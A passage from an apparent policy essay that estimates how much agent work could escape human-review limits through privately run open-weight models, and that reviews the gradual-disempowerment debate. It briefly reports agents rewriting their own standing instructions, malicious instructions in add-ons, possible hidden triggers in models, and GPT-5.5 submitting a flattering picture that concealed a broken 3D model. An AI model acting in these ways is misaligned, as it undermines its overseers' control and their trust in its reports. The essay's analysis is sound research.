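| Part of that whose operators ignore the limit (the evasion rate) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Output that escapes** | **1.3%** | **16%** |

Each high guess is at most two and a half times the low guess beside it, but the final high result is twelve times the low one. Both columns also assume that firms give agents all the work they can do, and firms are far from doing that today.

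### The work agents can do

An agent without a body can do at most the work that a person could do at a computer. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) measured something close to this. Using a US government database of what each occupation involves, it found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of all wages. The share of jobs that could be done from home was about 80% in professional services, 76% in finance, 25% in health care and 19% in construction.

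The wage figure suits an estimate of output better than the job count, because it gives more weight to better-paid work. It can still be too low or too high. A nurse counts as zero, although she spends part of each shift writing notes that an agent could write. A sales manager may count in full, although much of the job is persuading people. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman see 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, they also warn that it is hard to turn their figures into shares of output, because jobs depend on one another, and an architect's drawings, for example, are worth little if nobody can build from them.

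In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested how much digital work agents can finish. They collected 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, and gave agents the same brief and files the people had worked from. The projects included floor plans, advertisements and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

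If agents can do 41% of the work that earns 46% of wages, they can do about 19% of all work. That replaces the low guess of 35%. But this figure is based on a single model, and it would be about 10% using the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 21.3%. In the high case, agents learn to do all the work that people can do from home, and the limit is 46%, slightly below the guess of 50%.

The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, not office work in general, and leaves out projects that involve talking to clients, physical labour or results that take months to judge. Many of its projects involve video or 3D models, which may be harder for agents than the wholesaler's invoices. On the other hand, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a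 high score would not show that agents could take over a whole digital profession. Cost matters too. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 when a person did it.

Who checks the work also matters. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On GPT-5.5, which was not used in the tuning, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. A firm that replaced its human reviewer with a second agent might therefore send out a lot of work that its clients would reject.

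Other measures are higher or less definite. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and others on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. It found the best models approaching the quality of industry experts' work in the same month that agents scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference suggests that agents can do separate tasks long before they can deliver a finished project.

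Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, surveyed about 9,700 of its users and compared their answers with how they used Claude. Users said AI could do more of their work than Anthropic had seen Claude do, but less than a language model could do in theory. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These answers do not give a share for the whole economy, because about 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic left out people who rarely use Claude.

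### How much of it open-weight models can do

The best open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones on tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* includes 122 long tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon leads, passing 56 tasks (45.9%). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro passes 53 (43.4%), the same number as Opus 5.5 and about 95% as many as the leader.

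Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses OpenAI's tasks and rates models by comparing their work in pairs, gives a similar result. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 1856 and Opus 5.5 scores 1866, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 10-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons. The ratings are relative, so they don't measure how much of the work either model does acceptably.

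Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* seems to have no score for an open-weight model, and its ranking listed only closed models in July. But progress on the test has been so fast that even a short lag can matter a lot. An open-weight model four months behind the best closed one would have completed about 15.8% of projects in November, only 38% of Fable 5.2's total. A cautious range for the share of the work that open-weight models do well enough is therefore 0.38 to 0.95.

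Kimi's scores are also weak evidence of what a small firm can run. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, which would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards, so anyone who deploys the model needs a server. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) notes that anyone can now deploy the model independently, and the licence allows it. Moonshot asks for a separate agreement only from companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year.

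A model running on a gaming card might be nine months behind the best closed models, which is the middle of the range that Epoch AI estimated. Nine months before November, the best closed model was Opus 4.6, which completed 4.2% of the projects, a tenth of Fable 5.2's score. The model on the card may do even worse than that on whole projects, but if the lag stays the same, by the end of 2027 it could do roughly what the best closed model does now.

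### The private share and the evasion rate

Anthropic can describe its users' work in such detail because it passes through Anthropic's servers, but nobody can compile a similar index for privately run agents. Most open-weight use appears to run on providers' machines, so the private share today could easily be 5% or less. It may grow as small models become easier to set up. Gomes notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models circulate with official instructions and compressed versions for home computers.

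There is even less evidence about how many operators would ignore a limit, because no general limit exists. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models themselves. Some members argued that releasing weights makes laws against AI much harder, since "enforcement becomes pointless" afterwards. These enthusiasts' opinions may not predict what a wholesaler with a tax number would do. Evasion of Britain's television licence and New York's rifle register ranged from about 11% to more than 80%.

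Keeping the guesses for the private share and the evasion rate, and replacing the others, gives a new estimate.

| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work agents can do | 0.19 | 0.46 | Dingel and Neiman's share of wages, multiplied by 41.3% in the low case |
| Open-weight models good enough | 0.38 | 0.95 | A four-month lag on the Remote Labor Index; Snorkel AI's pass rates |
| Private share | 0.3 | 0.7 | Guess |
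| Evasion rate | 0.2 | 0.5 | Guess |
| **Output that escapes** | **0.4%** | **15%** | |

With these inputs, raising any one fraction from its low to its high value multiplies the result by 2.3 to 2.5. But the range for the private share is probably too narrow. If the share is 5% today, the low estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.07%. A range of 5% to 70% would change the result by a factor of 14, more than any other input. The private share is also one of the two inputs with the least evidence.

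The high estimate combines conditions that rarely occur in the same firm. To get 95% of the best model's performance, a firm needs an expensive server, and the firms that buy such servers tend to be large, audited and careful about the law. A three-person firm could hide an agent on a gaming graphics card much more easily, but the agent would be far less capable. For 15% of output to escape, small models would probably have to be as good as the best large ones are now, and agents would have to become more capable.

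Of the work that agents could do, about 2% would escape the limit in the low case (0.38 × 0.3 × 0.2) and 33% in the high case. Even in the high case, two-thirds of the work would be done by firms that obey the limit or through providers that could help enforce it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence, and output may not be the best measure of that. The wholesaler's invoice agent does work worth about $40,000 a year, the cost of a clerk, but pays out some €21 million. The larger figure may be a better guide to how much influence the wholesaler has handed over.

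### Which sectors would leak most?

Work is easiest to hide when the result is a file, anyone may sell it without a licence, and no outsider keeps records of how the seller made it. The ratings below are judgements based on these three conditions.

| Sector | Digital output | Licence to practise | Independent records | Likely escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Nearly all | None | Few | High |
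| Marketing | Most | None | Few on who did the work | High |
| Design | Most | Mainly for architects and engineers | Few | High |
| Bookkeeping | Nearly all | Often none | Banks and tax offices check the figures | Fairly high |
| Online trade | Pricing, orders and customer service | None for most goods | Marketplaces and payment companies | Medium |
| Banking | Most | The bank, and some senior staff | Extensive, with regular inspections | Low |
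| Law | Most | Lawyers | Courts see filings but not advice | Low to medium |
| Medicine | Notes, images and some diagnosis | Doctors, nurses and others | Hospitals, insurers and pharmacies | Low |
| Construction | Plans, bids and paperwork | Some trades | Building inspectors | Low |
| Care | Schedules and notes | Often the care home | Inspectors and families | Low |

Marketing is probably the most exposed field today. Scale Labs found that agents did best at jobs such as logos, advertisements, sound effects and written reports. People already leave much of this work to AI. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median session that produced a blog post or article contained one human instruction, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products. Clients can judge the quality of an article, but they can't tell whether anyone read it before sending it to them.

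Software has the same features, and customers rarely ask who wrote each line. But according to Welingelichte Kringen, agents still often fail at the programming projects in the Remote Labor Index. In design, agents can produce an acceptable logo but struggle to keep drawings of a house consistent from every side. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model alongside an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture would have missed the problem with the model.

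Outsiders can check a bookkeeper's figures. If an agent enters a payment twice, the books will not match the bank statement. These checks catch mistakes and fraud but don't show whether a person reviewed the agent's work, so they protect the client better than they enforce the limit on delegation. Online shops leave more evidence, because a marketplace can see prices change every few seconds through the night. That suggests a machine is setting them, although a person may have approved its rules.

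A professional licence works differently, because it makes someone answer for the result. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers' names were on the documents, so the judge didn't need access to anyone's computer. A lawyer who sends a client AI-written advice without reviewing it runs less risk, because no court sees it. Medicine has more of these checks. A pharmacist will not fill a prescription that lacks a prescriber's name, and a doctor who let an agent issue prescriptions unread could lose their licence.

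A sector can use AI heavily and still rarely evade limits on delegation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used public records of chats with AI and found that occupations in finance, computer science and the arts had the highest adoption rates. But a bank, for example, may run a large share of its agents privately and still have a low evasion rate, because its supervisors could take away its licence.

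Differences in compliance between industries have a large effect on the estimate. Professional, scientific and technical services make up about 8% of American output, and finance and insurance about 7.5%. This example assumes that agents can do 41% of the digital work in both, that open-weight models can do 95% of that, and that half of that work runs privately. If 40% of professional firms ignored the limit but only 5% of financial firms did, about 0.5% of national output would escape through professional services and 0.06% through finance. National accounts are too coarse to refine the estimate much further, because they put law firms and advertising agencies in the same industry.

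Little of the output from construction and care would escape limits on delegation, whatever operators did, because most of the work is physical. Even if a builder let an agent write every bid without reviewing it, people would still have to lay the bricks.

### How a limit changes the estimate

The private share and the evasion rate would both change once a limit came into force. Firms that run their own models today do so for reasons other than avoiding a limit, and may be happy to have a person check the results. If providers enforced a limit, other firms would move to private hardware purely to avoid it, which would raise both figures. If the private share rose from 5% to 50% and the evasion rate from 20% to 40%, twenty times as much work would escape, even with no change in the models or the work.

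Evaders may also take customers from firms that comply, depending on how much the human check costs. The wholesaler's clerk costs less than 0.2% of its turnover. If a rival dropped its clerk and passed on the whole saving, the price of a €400 order would fall by less than €1, and few customers would switch for that.

A bookkeeping firm is more vulnerable. Suppose it charges a client €110 a month and has costs of €100, including €40 for people to review the agent's work. A rival that skips the review has costs of €60. It can charge €75, almost a third less, and make a profit of €15, while the honest firm makes €10.

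How far evasion spreads depends on enforcement. Suppose that each year evaders win a fraction *g* of honest firms' customers, and inspectors shut down a fraction *d* of the evaders' business, sending those customers back to honest firms. The evaders' market share settles at *g* / (*g* + *d*), where the two flows are equal.

| Customers won by evaders each year (*g*) | Evaders' business shut down each year (*d*) | Evaders' eventual market share |
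|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |

The model is crude because it leaves out clients who want a person to check their accounts, perhaps because a bank will lend against them, and clients who leave after an agent makes an expensive mistake. It also ignores honest firms that start cheating to survive, which would speed up the shift. But it shows why a limit could hold for years in furniture wholesaling and fail in bookkeeping, even with the same inspectors. Exempting work where review makes up most of the cost would remove the strongest reason to cheat, but it would also exempt much of the work that agents are most likely to take over.

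### How much evasion do other rules face?

The informal economy is one check on the estimate. It consists mainly of legal work that people hide from the authorities to avoid taxes or regulations. In a 2018 study for the International Monetary Fund, Medina and Schneider estimated that it averaged 31.9% of GDP across 158 countries between 1991 and 2015. The figure was 7.2% in Switzerland and 62.3% in Bolivia. They inferred it from indirect signs such as the use of cash, and critics think this method produces figures that are too high. Italy's statistics office, which uses surveys and business records, put hidden and illegal activity at about 10% of GDP in 2022. That is around half of what estimates like Medina and Schneider's usually give for Italy.

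By that standard, an escape of 15% would be high for a rich country with effective tax collectors but ordinary for the world as a whole. But the two kinds of evasion would probably occur in different industries. Informal work is common on building sites and farms, in restaurants and in private homes, where customers can pay in cash. Unsupervised agents would be most common in design studios and software firms. A country could therefore have both, and inspectors who are good at finding undeclared builders might not know what to look for in a marketing agency.

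Informal businesses also tend to produce little per worker. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that about 60% of the world's workers were informal, roughly twice the informal share of output in Medina and Schneider's study. Many of these businesses stay small because they cannot borrow from a bank or sign contracts with large customers. An unsupervised agent would make a small business more productive, but it would not help it get loans or those contracts.

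Unlicensed software is a closer comparison, because copied programs run on private machines, as downloaded weights do. BSA, a trade group for software companies, estimated that 37% of the software installed on the world's personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, down from 43% in 2013. The rate was 15% in the United States and about 90% in a few countries. BSA estimates how much software people have installed and subtracts what they paid for. Its members benefit if governments think the problem is serious.

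Because nearly all of this software ran on users' own machines, BSA's figures are most comparable to the evasion rate. Using BSA's American rate of 15% would lower the low estimate of escaping output from 0.4% to about 0.3%, and using its worldwide rate of 37% would lower the high estimate from 15% to 11%.

Firms might evade a limit on delegation more often than they evade software licences. A firm that copies a program saves a fee of perhaps a few hundred dollars, while the wholesaler would save most of a clerk's salary by ignoring the limit. Software companies also lose money when people copy their products, so they look for offenders and sue them, and BSA has paid rewards to employees who report their employers. No company loses a sale when an agent pays an invoice that nobody reviewed. Many software companies have also moved to online subscriptions, which let them cut off a user who stops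 paying, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot cut off people who run their own copies.

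## Do privately run agents weaken human control or help to keep it?

An estimate of how much work could escape a limit on delegation counts all of it as a loss. Some people would count part of it as protection, because an agent that no company or government can switch off leaves some power with its owner. Others expect people to lose influence even if everyone owns a perfectly obedient agent.

### If everyone had an obedient agent

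Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that everyone has a faithful AI representative. He thinks people would still lose ground, because companies and states would have them too. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. With AI on both sides, the person's cheap model would face the best model the company could buy, running for as long as the company was willing to pay. Kulveit expects the cheap model to lose, though he says this is not clear. His research group tried to study bargaining between AIs but had to cut back the work for lack of money.

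He also expects companies to coordinate better. A company can have all its AIs share information and follow one strategy, while individuals' AIs serve owners who want different things. Suppose 100 wholesalers each employ an invoice clerk, and every time one of them replaces a clerk with an AI agent, all 100 owners lose political influence worth $600 each (an invented figure). An owner who replaces the clerk saves $40,000 and loses $600, so each owner gains by doing it, whatever the others do. If all 100 do it, each saves $40,000 but loses $60,000, and so ends up $20,000 worse off even though every agent obeyed its owner.

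All these owners would gain from a law that made everyone keep a clerk. But if their agents run on private machines, each owner could vote for the law and then secretly break it. Kulveit does not discuss where the models run, so this extends his argument.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is more pessimistic about such laws. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that politicians would promise human oversight but competition would keep them from delivering it. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, similarly describes a "vicious cycle" in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power.

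Owners may also have less control over their agents than Kulveit's thought experiment assumes. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, quotes security researchers who found that OpenClaw agents could change their own standing instructions without asking anyone. Roughly 15% of the add-ons researchers examined contained malicious instructions. Buterin also worries that a developer could train a hidden trigger into a model, and that publishing the weights might not reveal it.

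### An agent that nobody can switch off

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, nevertheless runs his own agent at home. He fears that people are getting used to "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI". Sokhansanj gives examples of work that suits local models because it needs privacy. Researchers have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. A lawyer who sends a client's secrets to a provider may lose the right to keep them out of court. He adds that activists can plan a campaign on a local model without leaving a record that a company or state could read.

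The other worry is that if most office work ran through a handful of providers, a government could stop a newspaper or a trade union from working by ordering those providers to cut it off. A newspaper with its own machines could carry on. In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreign access led Anthropic to take two models offline, which shows how quickly a cut-off can happen.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) makes a commercial version of the argument. If the companies that dominate search and shopping also control people's agents, the paper predicts more surveillance and more customers who cannot leave. It proposes agents that answer to their users, but says these would need capable models, public access to computing power, common technical standards and competition rules, so open weights are only part of the remedy.

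Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, supports open models for other reasons. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he calls for more American investment in them to support research and regain ground from China. Outsiders can learn more from a model they hold. CAISI, for example, could test GLM-5.2 on machines it rented. But studying a model reveals little about what a particular wholesaler's agent is doing with it.

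In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves and that keep power dispersed. He criticises people who want only to disperse power, because he thinks they have no good answer to the risk that AI disempowers humanity as a whole. Kulveit says personal AIs help "at the margin" and are worth building.

Kulveit and Buterin disagree more about who should coordinate. Kulveit thinks people need something like a state devoted to empowering its citizens. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. A limit on delegation requires a government strong enough to enforce it, and people like Buterin want private agents partly as protection against such a government.

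### What open weights add to the risk

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the extra harm people could do with them compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, recommended the same test. They knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed, but called this judgement tentative. Both papers predate the agents of 2026.

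Neither paper applied the test to delegation, but the prices assumed earlier are enough for a rough attempt. At $18,250 a year, a closed model is far cheaper than the clerk, so the wholesaler would delegate the invoices even if open weights did not exist. Open weights make a difference for cheaper work. If a person did another task of the same size for $10,000 a year, switching to a closed model would cost more, but switching to a hosted open-weight model at $1,825 would save money.

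The answer changes once providers have to enforce a limit on delegation. The wholesaler could then no longer use a closed model without a clerk supervising it, so any unsupervised agent it ran on its own graphics card would exist only because of open weights. The marginal risk of open weights in this case therefore depends on the law as well as the model.

The choice of baseline also matters. If evaluators compare each new model with those already public, a long series of releases could add a great deal even though each one adds very little. Bateman and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as an open research question.

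### Who gains when every firm owns the same agent?

The bookkeeping firm charges each client €110 a month, of which €40 pays for human review and €10 is profit. The first firm to drop the review can keep its price and raise its profit to €50. Once every rival does the same, competition pushes the price towards €70 and each firm's profit back to €10, so the €40 saving goes to the clients.

In 1958 the economist Willard Cochrane described American agriculture as a treadmill. Farmers who bought new machines early profited until their neighbours bought them too and crop prices fell. After that, farmers needed the machines to stay in business. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of new technology in the United States since 1948, while consumers received most of the rest. If free models follow the same pattern, most of the gain will reach customers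 through lower prices.

There is less evidence about AI itself. AT&T saved 80% to 90% in some applications, which suggests that large buyers gain, but nobody seems to have traced how much of the savings reaches the company's customers or staff.

Owning an agent does give a firm lasting power over providers. If only closed models could do the wholesaler's invoices, and the makers of those models faced little competition, the makers could charge almost as much as a clerk costs. They can't while the wholesaler can run a free model for $1,800 a year, and this protection doesn't weaken when rivals own the same model.

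The clerk gets no such protection. She could buy a card and offer to do the invoices with her own agent, but the wholesaler would not pay her much more than $1,800 for work it could do itself at that price. She had bargaining power because the wholesaler needed her. She would have to sell something the agent lacks, such as her knowledge of which suppliers cheat.

Duvenaud doubts that owning AI would protect people for long, even if they owned all of it. He points to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. The comparison is imperfect, because the aristocrats owned the old source of wealth and agent owners would hold the new one. Still, owning a model that anyone can copy brings no special income, because such income goes to people who own something scarce. Duvenaud also says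 he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep at least a small share forever.

### Free weights and scarce machines

The scarce resources may be chips, electricity and data. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's large, expensive AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which gave way to small computers that people could own. That precedent is encouraging, but much of the world's computing later moved back into data centres, and three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) now sell more than half of all cloud infrastructure. Most of their servers run Linux, which is free, so free software did not prevent this concentration.

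Buterin's tests show what a well-off individual can run. A laptop with a top Nvidia chip generated 90 tokens a second with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, but could not run the 122-billion-parameter version. Two machines with 128 GB of memory ran the larger model at 18 and 22 tokens a second, but he finds anything below 50 too slow. The smaller model wrote a simple game on the first attempt but failed on a difficult cryptography problem, which he eventually gave to Claude. He concludes that laptops are not powerful enough for an agent that improves software on its own, and suggests that people who cannot afford such a laptop share a computer with friends.

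The newsletter *Conversations-32* estimates that hardware to match a $2,400-a-year Claude subscription would cost about $250,000, or roughly 20 times the subscription price when spread over five years. The hardware figure is one writer's unverified estimate, and the subscription limits how much a customer can use.

Making a new open model takes far more hardware than running one. The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign, calls for several American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading GPUs each. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, the chips for one laboratory would cost $300 million. Private users therefore depend on a few rich organisations for their next model.

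A provider can also see how thousands of firms' agents succeed and fail and, where its contracts allow, use that to improve its models. A wholesaler that runs a private agent keeps its records to itself but can learn only from its own invoices. Electricity for one graphics card costs little, but Duvenaud expects that in a much larger machine economy people might eventually have to compete with AI for power or land.

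Free weights therefore spread the ability to do routine work more than the ability to do the hardest work. Today that favours the view that privately run agents help to keep human control, since routine tasks such as paying invoices need little computing power. It does not answer Kulveit's point about a cheap model facing an expensive one.

### Whom would a limit on providers favour?

Buterin argues that attempts to slow technology are unstable because whoever "cheats" the most gets ahead, though he accepts that restraint sometimes works for a long time, as it has with nuclear weapons. A limit that bound only providers' customers would worsen this instability, because firms could escape it legally.

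Which firms could escape the limit would depend on the work. For routine tasks, any firm with a gaming card and someone to maintain it could. For harder tasks, suppose a firm needs a $400,000 server that lasts four years and two engineers at $150,000 each. That comes to $400,000 a year before electricity, or the cost of ten clerks. The large retailer that could replace 37 of its accounts staff would save $1.48 million a year in wages, far more than it would spend. The wholesaler, with one clerk, would have to stay with the provider and accept the limit.

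Such a rule would suit neither side, because it would do little to slow delegation by large firms and would hold back the small firms that open weights are supposed to help. If the duty fell on the operator wherever the model ran, self-hosting would give no legal advantage. Firms could still cheat, but large ones would find it harder to hide.

Buterin also prefers to hold users liable, because they decide what the AI does. He thinks user liability gives governments less reason to demand closed models or identity checks. He answers the objection that many users could not pay for serious harm by saying that the average customer of an AI company could, so developers would still have to offer safe products. That reply is weaker for free models, whose developers may never hear from their users.

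### Rules that users adopt themselves

Sokhansanj wants governance to come from the people who build and use local AI. He proposes optional "ethical runtime environments", software that runs around a model and enforces limits the model's owner has chosen. For instance, a therapist might use one to block output that could harm patients, or a researcher might use one to keep a log.

Buterin has built something similar for himself. His agent can read his email and message him, but he has to confirm any message to someone else. For payments, he suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. He hopes that people and AI make different mistakes, so that requiring both to agree catches more of them. If each misses 10% of fraudulent invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the person approves whatever the AI proposes, they still miss 10%. The experiments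 on recruiters and radiologists suggest that real reviewers fall somewhere in between.

Buterin's setup shows that a sign-off rule is technically easy to implement on private hardware, but he adopted it to protect his own money and secrets. The wholesaler's agent pays out about €80,000 a day, and once it became reliable, the owner would have little self-interested reason to keep confirming payments.

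For rules that cover more than one user, Sokhansanj proposes "polycentric governance", an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Regulators, professional bodies, unions and open-source communities would each make rules and copy what worked elsewhere. He admits that this would take a lot of coordination, that enforcement would be uneven, and that bad actors could pick the weakest rules. The successful communities Ostrom studied usually also monitored whether members followed the rules. A trade association of wholesalers could ask its members to keep their clerks, but it could not easily check who had complied, and non-members could undercut those who did.

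He would reward careful users with a safe harbour, which is legal protection against claims for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen. Ohio already offers one to organisations that take reasonable precautions against data breaches, though critics say such laws mainly protect powerful companies. A safe harbour would also give firms with few assets to lose in a lawsuit little reason to take more care.

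### Reserving a few decisions for people

A government could leave private use of AI agents unrestricted but require a person to make certain decisions with serious consequences, as some American states have begun to do. Since January 2025, health insurers in California may refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other qualified health professional makes the decision, though they may still use AI to help. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care but let therapists use it for paperwork.

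Both laws apply wherever the model runs. Enforcement is also easier than for the invoice agent, because insurers and therapists need licences and a patient who is refused treatment has a reason to complain. Transformer published a proposal to restrict the model instead, by releasing some future weights only to verified users for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. This restriction would keep such models from ordinary private users, and one leaked copy could defeat it.

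Buterin's emergency measure would also spare private users. If liability proved too weak, he would fit industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, with a part that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permit each week. The wholesaler's agent, which runs on a consumer card, would keep paying invoices. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in a crisis. If consumer chips made up a tenth of all capacity, stopping every industrial chip would cut it by 90%, the low end of that range.

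A law could require people to decide on arrests, evictions and the use of force, which are few compared with all the payments in an economy. Such limits could preserve the power of soldiers and officials to refuse an order, which *Gradual Disempowerment* lists as a source of influence. They cannot address the concern about the total amount of delegation, because they leave most of it unrestricted.

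Governments make those decisions, so hobbyists with private agents would hardly affect such a law. The difficulty would be getting governments to bind themselves. Buterin expects safety rules to exempt the military by default. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to check each other's compliance.
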